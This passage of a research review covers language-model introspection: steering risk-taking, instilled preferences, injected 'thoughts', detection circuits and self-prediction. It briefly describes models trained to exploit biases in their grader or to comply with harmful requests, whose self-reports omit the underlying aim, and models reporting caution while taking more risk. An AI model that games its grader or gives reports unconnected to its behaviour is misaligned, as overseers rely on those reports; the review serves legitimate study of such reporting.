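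The insecure-code model also misjudged which answers were its own. Given one of its answers and an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. A model might know that its code is insecure and still consider itself a well-meaning assistant, so this does not directly contradict Betley and colleagues. But it shows that a general self-description need not follow from a behaviour. In preliminary work on the activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. They also had the models rate one another's answers, which could have shown whether training shifted judgements about others. But all the models rated harmless answers as more harmful than they were and harmful ones as less harmful, as they did with their own, so they may just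 have favoured the middle of the scale.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered risk-taking in four open models without fine-tuning them. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires and behaviour with two games, in which a player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a growing reward that may be lost. Steering with directions taken from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions taken from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaire answers.

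Directions from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", seemed to affect both behaviour and self-reports. But when the researchers removed components for surface features, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined behaviour directions with opposing self-report directions. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations moved the behaviour and the report opposite ways, so a model could report more caution while taking more risk.

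This is compatible with a single direction that shifts both choices and reports, because the directions came from different sources. Wang and colleagues trained on many kinds of choice, whose main common feature was risk. Kocielnik and colleagues took each own-choice direction from one game, and it kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it may have represented something closer to "turn over more cards". They also suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a link that is weak beforehand. On present evidence, one representation of a liking for risk can affect both choices and reports, but a model does not always use it.

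### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

A model can easily get a single word such as "risk" right for the wrong reasons. Plunkett and colleagues therefore trained models to have arbitrary preferences and asked the models to report them as numbers. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and each decision-maker had a randomly chosen weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

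Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used almost the same method. One of their prompts asks the model to imagine that it is Prometheus and choose a hotel. Suppose the random draw gives Prometheus the weights −30, 60, −12, 48 and −24. The researchers rescale them so that the largest is 100 or −100, which makes them −50, 100, −20, 80 and −40. The value of a hotel is then

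U(x) = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight for an attribute, xᵢ is the hotel's figure for it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest figures allowed. The hotels below come from the prompt, while the weights and ranges are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Range | Weight | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0–10 | −50 | +10.5 |
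| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 200–500 | 100 | +10.0 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2–5 | −20 | −6.0 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 30–60 | 80 | −24.0 |
| Age (years) | 0 | 2 | 0–50 | −40 | +1.6 |

Hotel A is 9 decibels quieter than Hotel B, a difference of −0.3 of the range, so noise contributes −0.3 × 80 = −24. The effects add up to −7.9, so Prometheus prefers Hotel B. Most people would choose Hotel A, which is nearer, larger, quieter, newer and better rated. The training examples contain only the hotels and the preferred option, so the model has to work out from many choices that Prometheus likes noise.

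The researchers then fit a formula to the model's new choices to find the weights it actually uses, which might be −10, 100, −60, 60 and −20. In separate conversations, they ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute. The correlation between the weights in use and the hidden weights measures how well the model has learned to choose, and is 0.89 in this example. The correlation between the weights in use and the reported weights measures how accurate the report is. It is 0.97 if the model reports −30, 90, −40, 40 and −10, but −0.14 if it reports what an ordinary guest would want, such as −60, 50, 80, −70 and −30.

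Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights the fine-tuned models used in their choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 and 0.87, and with the weights the models reported at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' reports correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models used at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge cannot explain the result.

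A constant push towards one concept can hardly explain the reported weights either, because the right answer differs between Macbeth and Thor. Trying out a single choice would not be enough, since it yields "A" or "B" but no weights. The model must have information about each decision-maker's preferences that it can turn into numbers, at least roughly.

But the preferences belong to Macbeth or Prometheus. The prompt tells the model to imagine being someone else, then asks how heavily "you" weighed each attribute. One model can hold 100 conflicting sets of preferences. An accurate answer shows that the model knows how it chooses when it plays Macbeth. It might know this the way a reader knows a character in a novel, without representing itself as the one playing the part.

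### Training a model to report

Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models examples of correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people's reports of their own weights is about 0.80. The researchers don't claim that the models introspect, because training on the choices might have created the ability to report the weights as a side effect.

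Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train a more general ability to describe learned behaviour. They gave hundreds of copies of a model different behaviours, such as making up times or playing down fire risks, then trained a single adapter across the copies to make each describe its own. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of three sizes named their new behaviour less than 10% of the time when asked general questions about themselves. With the adapter, the smallest model named its behaviour 38% of the time and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, 77%, when tested on behaviours that had not appeared in the adapter's training.

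The low rate without the adapter is evidence against the idea that models readily describe whatever they learn. Answering "risk or safety?" is easier than saying, without a hint, what is unusual about oneself. The high rate with the adapter also leaves fewer ways for a report to bypass the behaviour. The same adapter produces different reports when attached to different copies, and it was not trained on the behaviours it is tested on, so the difference must come from what each copy has learned. The report might still depend on a by-product of that learning, such as a tendency to use words about fire, rather than on what makes the model play down the risk.

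Such reports can also omit a lot. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a model already trained to exploit biases in the system that graded its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 resulting behaviours, compared with two without it, but never reported the aim that connected them. In another test, some models had learned to comply with harmful requests in code. Reports produced with an adapter revealed that the models complied with harmful requests, but did not mention the code.

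### When reports catch up with choices

Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reports can also appear without any training in reporting, long after the model has learned to choose. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-32B on the decisions of 100 characters and saved copies during training. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports.

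If one simple change had produced both the description and the behaviour, they should have improved together. The delay suggests that the early model had the preferences in a form that affected its choices but not its reports. Model size also seems to matter. Five Qwen3 models all learned to choose about equally well, but only the 32B model began to recover the reporting accuracy it had lost early in training. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative correlations for reports, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain.

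Atkinson and colleagues looked for the difference by removing the adapter one layer at a time, starting from either end of the 64-layer network. In the later copy, removing it affected the choices and reports about 5 or 6 layers earlier than in the early copy. The preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the layers that do this.

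To test this, they controlled where a smaller model could store what it learned. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, did not report accurately when every layer had an adapter. When they put adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate. Restricting the adapters to the later layers left accuracy near zero or below, so the improvement did not come from having fewer weights to train.

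This is some of the best evidence that explicit representation matters for self-reports. A preference in the late layers can guide a choice, but there may be no later processing that could turn it into a number. The same preference in the early layers is available both for making a choice and for reporting a number. Whether a preference counts as explicit therefore depends on the task, as well as on whether a probe could find it.

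The delay may not occur in every model. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 4 31B, and its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. As before, a model that reported accurately held its preferences earlier in the network. When they let the trained Qwen model reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Writing may give the model another way to access preferences that it cannot report immediately.

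### Comparing what choices and reports rely on

Accurate reports could still come from a second copy of the preferences that doesn't affect the choices. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this with small adapters, each trained on one new character. They made 32 pairs, each with one adapter built on the early copy of Qwen3-32B and one on the later copy. Both adapters in a pair produced good choices, but only the one on the later copy produced accurate reports.

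They then switched each adapter on gradually and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the model's answers. This gave one list of scores for choices and another for reports, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how much the two tasks rely on the same parts. For example, if an adapter had three parts that scored 3, 1 and 0 for choices and 2, 2 and 0 for reports, the similarity would be 0.89. With report scores of 0, 1 and 3, it would be 0.10.

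The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 was the most important layer for both choices and reports. In the others, it was layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for choices, so the most important layer for reports ran before the most important layer for choices.

These scores only estimate cause and effect, so the researchers also kept just the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. Two separate copies of the preferences are therefore unlikely to be the general explanation. If the report is about the preferences, and the same stored preferences produce both answers, the report is grounded in what it describes.

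However, the method does not reliably identify individual models. Scores among the accurate reporters varied so much that a score one standard deviation below their average was 0.08, the same as the inaccurate reporters' average. The two groups were also built on different copies of the model, so the stage of training may explain some of the difference between them. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early copy alone, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.20. The preferences were much simpler than most traits, with five weights and a known formula.

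The overlap does not rule out what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that reports accurately without using what drives its choices. Low similarity is not enough to identify one, since the measure may miss what the two tasks have in common. A more direct test would change Prometheus's liking for noise only in the parts of the adapter that matter for choices. If the model then chose the quieter hotel but still reported that Prometheus liked noise, its earlier reports had been accurate without depending on what drove its choices.

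## Whether models detect changes to their own internal states

Training changes many things in a model at once, so it is hard to tell what a later self-report depends on. An experimenter who adds a steering vector during a single answer has more control. The text stays the same, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and when, and the model has had no training on examples about the change. If the model reports the change, the report must somehow depend on its activations.

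### Injecting a thought

To make a concept injection vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave a model the message "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same message with other words in place of "bread", which left a vector for what was specific to bread.

In the test, a message tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. In injection trials, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the model's answer. Control trials omit this step.

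Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, a model had to answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model can infer the injection from its own words. One answer from Claude Opus 4.1 did not count for this reason. After a vector for amphitheatres was injected into a late layer, the model denied noticing anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

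Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the publicly available Claude models reported a thought in 100 control trials. Some versions trained to refuse fewer requests gave many false alarms, and models trained only to predict text did no better in injection trials than in control trials. Models usually missed weak injections, while very strong ones took over the answer, including one that produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

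Lindsey treated the "yes" as indirect evidence of metarepresentation because there is no obvious reason a bread vector would make that word more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, for a similar reason, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part of the experiment the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

### Other reasons to answer "yes"

Any large disturbance might make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say "yes" more often.

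*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about tests on 14 open models, points out that counting a model's answers can hide a shift in the scores behind them. A model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing their scores. Suppose "yes" scores 10 points below "no" when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 2 points below when it is asked about injected thoughts. An injection that adds 3 points to "yes" in both cases raises the chance of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09% for the first question and from 12% to 73% for the second.

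In the 14 models, injection moved the scores for the two kinds of question by about the same amount on average, though individual models differed widely in both directions. In several models, injection also pushed answers towards "no" on questions whose answer is plainly "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. Injection may therefore weaken confident answers, whether "yes" or "no". Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, also consider the yes-or-no question unreliable for small models, but say that larger ones such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

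More specifically, a steered model might say "yes" only because that lets it mention the injected topic. If the topic is bread, "Yes, I detect a thought about" leads naturally to "bread", while "no" would end the answer there. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Either answer then let it mention the injected topic, but Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, that detection would earn a reward but that mentioning any concept would bring a penalty. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms. A tendency to mention the topic therefore cannot be the main explanation, though a general loss of confidence could still contribute.

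### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in any control run. In injection trials, the detection rate depended heavily on the layer, peaking at 54% of usable answers in Qwen and 32% in Llama. But at no layer did either model name the right concept more than 14% of the time.

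The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. When the researchers asked Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so "apple" may have been its default answer.

Lederman and Mahowald also changed how often models named the injected concept without much changing how often they detected an injection. In one experiment, they edited the conversation to make it look as if the model had acknowledged the instructions with "Bread" instead of "Ok". In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected it about as often as before, but named the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer.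 Timing fits the same pattern, since Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but name the right concept only because the vector keeps steering them towards it. Dienes and Perner warned about this combination, in which one state registers an oddity and another supplies the word. A different test in the forum post supports this. It asked models whether they detected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the experimenter had injected "oceans" than when the experimenter had injected a remote concept, such as "masquerades".

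A newer experiment suggests that steering is not always the whole explanation. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. They showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image, asked for the first word that came to mind, and injected a concept while it answered. It gave the injected word in 3.3% of trials. When they instead asked whether a thought had been injected and what it was, Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in 31.3% of trials. It falsely reported an injected thought in three of 972 trials without an injection, and never reported one when they added a random vector of the same relative strength.

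Gemma clearly named the injected concept more often when asked about thoughts. The question may have let it use a record of the concept, or may only have made an unusual noun a more likely answer, so that the same steering had more effect. None of the other models that could be compared showed this increase. The evidence that models detect the content of an injection, and not just its presence, therefore comes mainly from one open model and the Claude models.

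### Altered activations and altered text

A model might detect something odd without identifying its own processing as the source. Singh and colleagues tested for this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only answers were "injected thought" and "no change", Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as injections. When they added the answer "altered text", Llama did little better than chance and usually chose altered activations. Gemma 3 27B usually chose no change, and Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported anything.

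The three-answer test is more informative than the two-answer test. Telling a model it is obsessed with bread also changes its activations, so when it has only two answers to choose from, "injected thought" may be the less wrong one. A model that represented the source of the change should have been able to use the third answer when it was available. But Qwen hardly detected injections even in the simpler test, so only two of the models had shown an ability that the harder test could challenge. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

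In an earlier, related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into models while they read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept as their "thought" and still copy the sentence correctly. But they could have done this without representing either the concept or the sentence as a thought, if they copied the sentence from the input tokens and the injected vector determined which concept they named.

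In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if the experimenter had also injected "bread" into its activations before that point in the reply. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations as well as the text. However, a simple check of whether the word matched the activations might be enough to produce this result, without any state that represents an intention.

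Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that even Gemma easily confused the two sources. It reported the injected concept as visible in the grey image in 23% of trials, and in 51% when they doubled the injection strength. When the image showed an unrelated object, correct reports of an injected thought fell from 35% to 3%. They fell to zero when Gemma had to answer the question about injection before saying what the image showed. The researchers also made vectors from pictures and added them where the model processes the image. Gemma then reported seeing the object in about half of trials and almost never reported an injection. If Gemma has a state that marks a concept as its own thought, small changes to the task can override it.

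### A circuit for detection

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". They used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into interpretable features, and found two groups of features that mattered. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection respond to a push in some direction and suppress the gate features.

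An invented example shows how such a circuit could detect a push in either of two opposite directions. Let *a* be the size of the push, positive in one direction and negative in the other. One carrier outputs *a* when *a* is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −*a* when *a* is negative and 0 otherwise. If the gate's activity is 3 minus the sum of these outputs, it is 3 without an injection and 1 when *a* is 2 or −2, so a push in either direction weakens the "no". Gemma has hundreds of thousands of possible carriers, covering many directions, and no small group of them is essential.

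When the researchers reset the gates to the activity they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model's answer had to begin with "yes", resetting the gates lowered the rate at which it could name the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming seems to depend largely on other parts of the network. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into normal runs made the model report injections that had not happened, up to 25% of the time.

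The circuit is much weaker in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text. About 40% of the time, that version reported a thought whether or not one had been injected. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs did not need to be about injections or any other particular subject.

The researchers then trained a bias vector, a fixed vector that they added at every step, to improve the model's reports. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. In the best layer, it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the rate at which the model both detected and correctly named the concept by 55, without adding false alarms. Removing a direction that makes the model refuse requests also raised detection, from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

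Such large gains may not mean that the model got better at distinguishing injections from normal processing. Suppose the evidence for an injection averages 0 in control trials and 4 in injection trials, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A model that says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds 5 will catch 16% of injections and have practically no false alarms. If training lowers the threshold to 3 without changing the evidence, the model will catch 84% and raise a false alarm about once in 700 control trials. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of a high threshold. When their models answered "no" despite an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than in control runs, before later layers restored the "no".

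These results can support either side. Macar and colleagues argue that the process is complex, depends on the model's internal state, and is more than a general push towards "yes". In a quarter of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, two exactly opposite vectors both triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction could not explain. Singh and colleagues reply that an anomaly detector would also respond to unusual activity in many directions, and that the bias vector shows how much the reports depend on a habit of answering acquired in training. The bias vector changes reports while apparently leaving the underlying detection mostly unchanged, which resembles the separation Singh and colleagues want to see. But this separates reporting an anomaly from detecting one, and does not show whether the detector represents the anomaly as something in the model.

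### Finding where the change is

A task that doesn't ask for a "yes" or "no" answer avoids much of the argument about bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to answer with a label or "none" in its first token, before it could read anything it had written. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 48%, 72% and 84% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. False alarms were a problem, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection with the digits shuffled.

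They found that one group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer influenced where the model located it. They also copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the later heads' run in about 39% of trials and the word from the first group's run in about 4%. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, though they studied a different task and examined heads one at a time.

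Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the change was caused internally and the model's report of it meets Lindsey's criteria. This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection". The state that the later heads read meets this report's definition of an explicit representation, because it encodes a position in a form the network uses. But that state might represent only "there is something odd about the sixth word", which is no more about the model than "the sixth word is misspelt".

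Other experiments suggest that the position of an injected vector is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to find which one from the activations just before the model's answer. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe found the right sentence 98% of the time, while the model scored 11%, which is chance. By the end of basic training, the probe scored 99% and the model 90%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37%. An injection therefore leaves a trace of its location in any network of this design, and training may only have to teach the model to use it. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same trace as the probe. They also cite *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), in which linear probes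 recovered information about interventions even when the models' own reports were unreliable.

Models can also detect changes that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences by setting a random share of the values to zero or adding random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models tested could identify the disturbed sentence at least 80% of the time, and most did so perfectly. The models still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly, so they were not just drawn to the disturbed one. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, most models also said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. These are real reports of internal changes, but the models can make them using a signal that doesn't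 represent a thought.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

In a second kind of test, researchers ask the model to learn what its unaltered activations are. People can learn to influence their own brain activity by watching a live measure of it, a technique called biofeedback or neurofeedback. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique for language models.

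The researchers first chose a direction in the activations of one layer. They ran the model on each sentence, averaged the activations over its tokens, and measured how far the average pointed along that direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if the measurement was high and 0 if it was low. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

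The sentences described moral and immoral acts. One direction came from a probe trained to tell these apart, and the others were those along which the activations varied most. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best with the probe's direction and, among the others, did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations. In further tests, models that had seen such examples could also, when asked, write sentences that moved the measurement up or down.

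Singh and colleagues object that a model could do all this just by recognising immoral acts. To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so the resulting direction had no simple meaning. The measurement still came from the model's own activations, but the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

For the directions with the most variation, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers only on the model's input, the token vectors before any layer had processed them. These classifiers usually predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They think the results on control have a similar explanation, since a model can write about immoral acts on request without monitoring its activations.

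The comparison with input-only classifiers removes the reason to think that the original task needed access to internal states. The result with shuffled labels is weaker evidence that models lack such access, because the resulting direction probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found such directions harder to learn. A model might have some access to its activations but be unable to infer from examples which of many arbitrary directions the experimenter means.

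Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used the design to test whether models can report which of two conflicting beliefs is dominant. For example, a model may have learned in training that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt claims it is Rome. The labels again came from the activations. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the strength of the trained belief at least as well as the models did, with 50% accuracy against 46% for Llama 3 70B and 57% against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The names alone therefore contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, though this doesn't show that the models did badly, because the classifier had learned from 450 examples and the models had seen only 30.

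Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected a state for the false answer while keeping the text the same, and the models' reports shifted to match. This is better evidence because reading the text could not have produced the shift. Singh and colleagues reply that a model which estimates the label from the two names would also change its estimate if someone strengthened its representation of one name. The report would then depend on an internal state about Rome rather than one about the model's belief.

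*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier experiments on control neither ensured privileged access nor ruled out superficial mechanisms. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might raise its score. It might learn from the conversation which sentences score well, choose sentences by consulting its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Only the last two involve acting on its own activations. Having another model write the sentences rules out the second explanation, which helps researchers test the other two separately. The paper reports that models have limited control over their activations.

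### What would separate anomaly detection from self-representation

A model that represents its own state should do more than respond to anything unusual, as an anomaly detector does. It should also treat the same content differently depending on whether it came from the text or from the model's own processing. Researchers could test this by comparing an injection of "bread" with a prompt that moves the activations about as far in the same direction. They would stop the injection before the model answers, so that steering could not supply the word. They would then ask the model whether bread was in the text, in its processing, in both or in neither, and ask the same question about another model whose text it had read.

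Success would show that the model can tell the sources apart, and researchers could then look for the state that makes this possible. In a similar search, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to report an injection but didn't control what source Gemma gave for the concept. With the prompt that asked about injection first, adding this direction raised correct reports of injected thoughts from zero to 39%. With another prompt, it made Gemma say "yes" more often, but correct reports stayed at 3% and Gemma often still described the concept as something it saw.

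The decisive result would be a direction that controls whether the model reports a concept as something it thought or something it read, because a mere anomaly detector would have no state representing that difference. Changing the direction should turn "I was thinking of bread" into "I read about bread", and back again, while the model still names bread and raises no more false alarms than before. This should also work for concepts that the researchers did not use to find the direction, and leave the model's answers about another model's thoughts unchanged.

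## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

A model that has a self-model should know things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence does not. Researchers can test this without examining the model's activations. They ask both the model and an outsider what the model does, then check the answers against its behaviour. Psychologists made this comparison with people long before researchers tried it with language models.

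### People and their observers

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which doubled how often they later gave related answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked to explain those answers, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons such as their mother using Tide.

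These mistakes were systematic. People who only read a description of the word experiment judged which pairs would have an effect, and their judgements resembled the students' own reports, though both groups were wrong.

Nisbett and Bellows made the comparison more carefully. Women read a long file on a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, to measure each detail's effect on the ratings. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the file estimated the same influences from one-line summaries.

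On intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the observers' estimates did so at 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups agreed closely on all four judgements, with correlations between their answers of 0.77 to 0.99.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what influences people. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only be reporting why people usually enjoy parties. Their only advantage over an observer may be that they can check that their worst enemies weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

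*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own cognitive processes. Subjects who can tell what influenced them will agree with observers whose theory happens to be right, which could explain the result for intelligence. The applicant study also compared group averages over only five details, so it did not measure what had influenced any particular reader. Critics who reanalysed its data concluded that the readers did have some access. Subjects who only match an observer therefore provide ambiguous evidence, and a clear advantage over a well-informed observer is more informative.

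### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models can predict themselves better than an outsider can. Suppose a user asks a model for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask the model what the second character of its response would be. The right answer is "o". They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the rest of the question and just answer the quoted prompt. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing.

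Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task not in the examples. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
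|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama worse than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data did not close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples, levelling off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, an older model, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than other models did.

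The trained models also had some information about how likely their different responses were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On one task, training Llama on its own responses reduced the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but training GPT-4o on Llama's responses reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples gave only the most likely response, not these probabilities.

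In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

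The ability was narrow, however. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect when a user's opinion would bias their answers. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate with each other.

### Why simulation would give the same advantage

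Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own responses. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might compute "Fuji", and later layers might then extract the "u". Another model might compute "Everest" and answer "v". This second model could learn some patterns in the first model's responses from 30,000 examples, but it can't run the first model's weights.

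This explains most of the results. The layers that compute a response also compute how likely the alternatives are, which would account for the calibrated probabilities. Fine-tuning that changes the response also changes the simulation. A model that must answer at once can't write a whole story internally to find out its main character's name. The training may mainly teach a model to apply the question to its simulated response, which would explain why untrained models do so badly.

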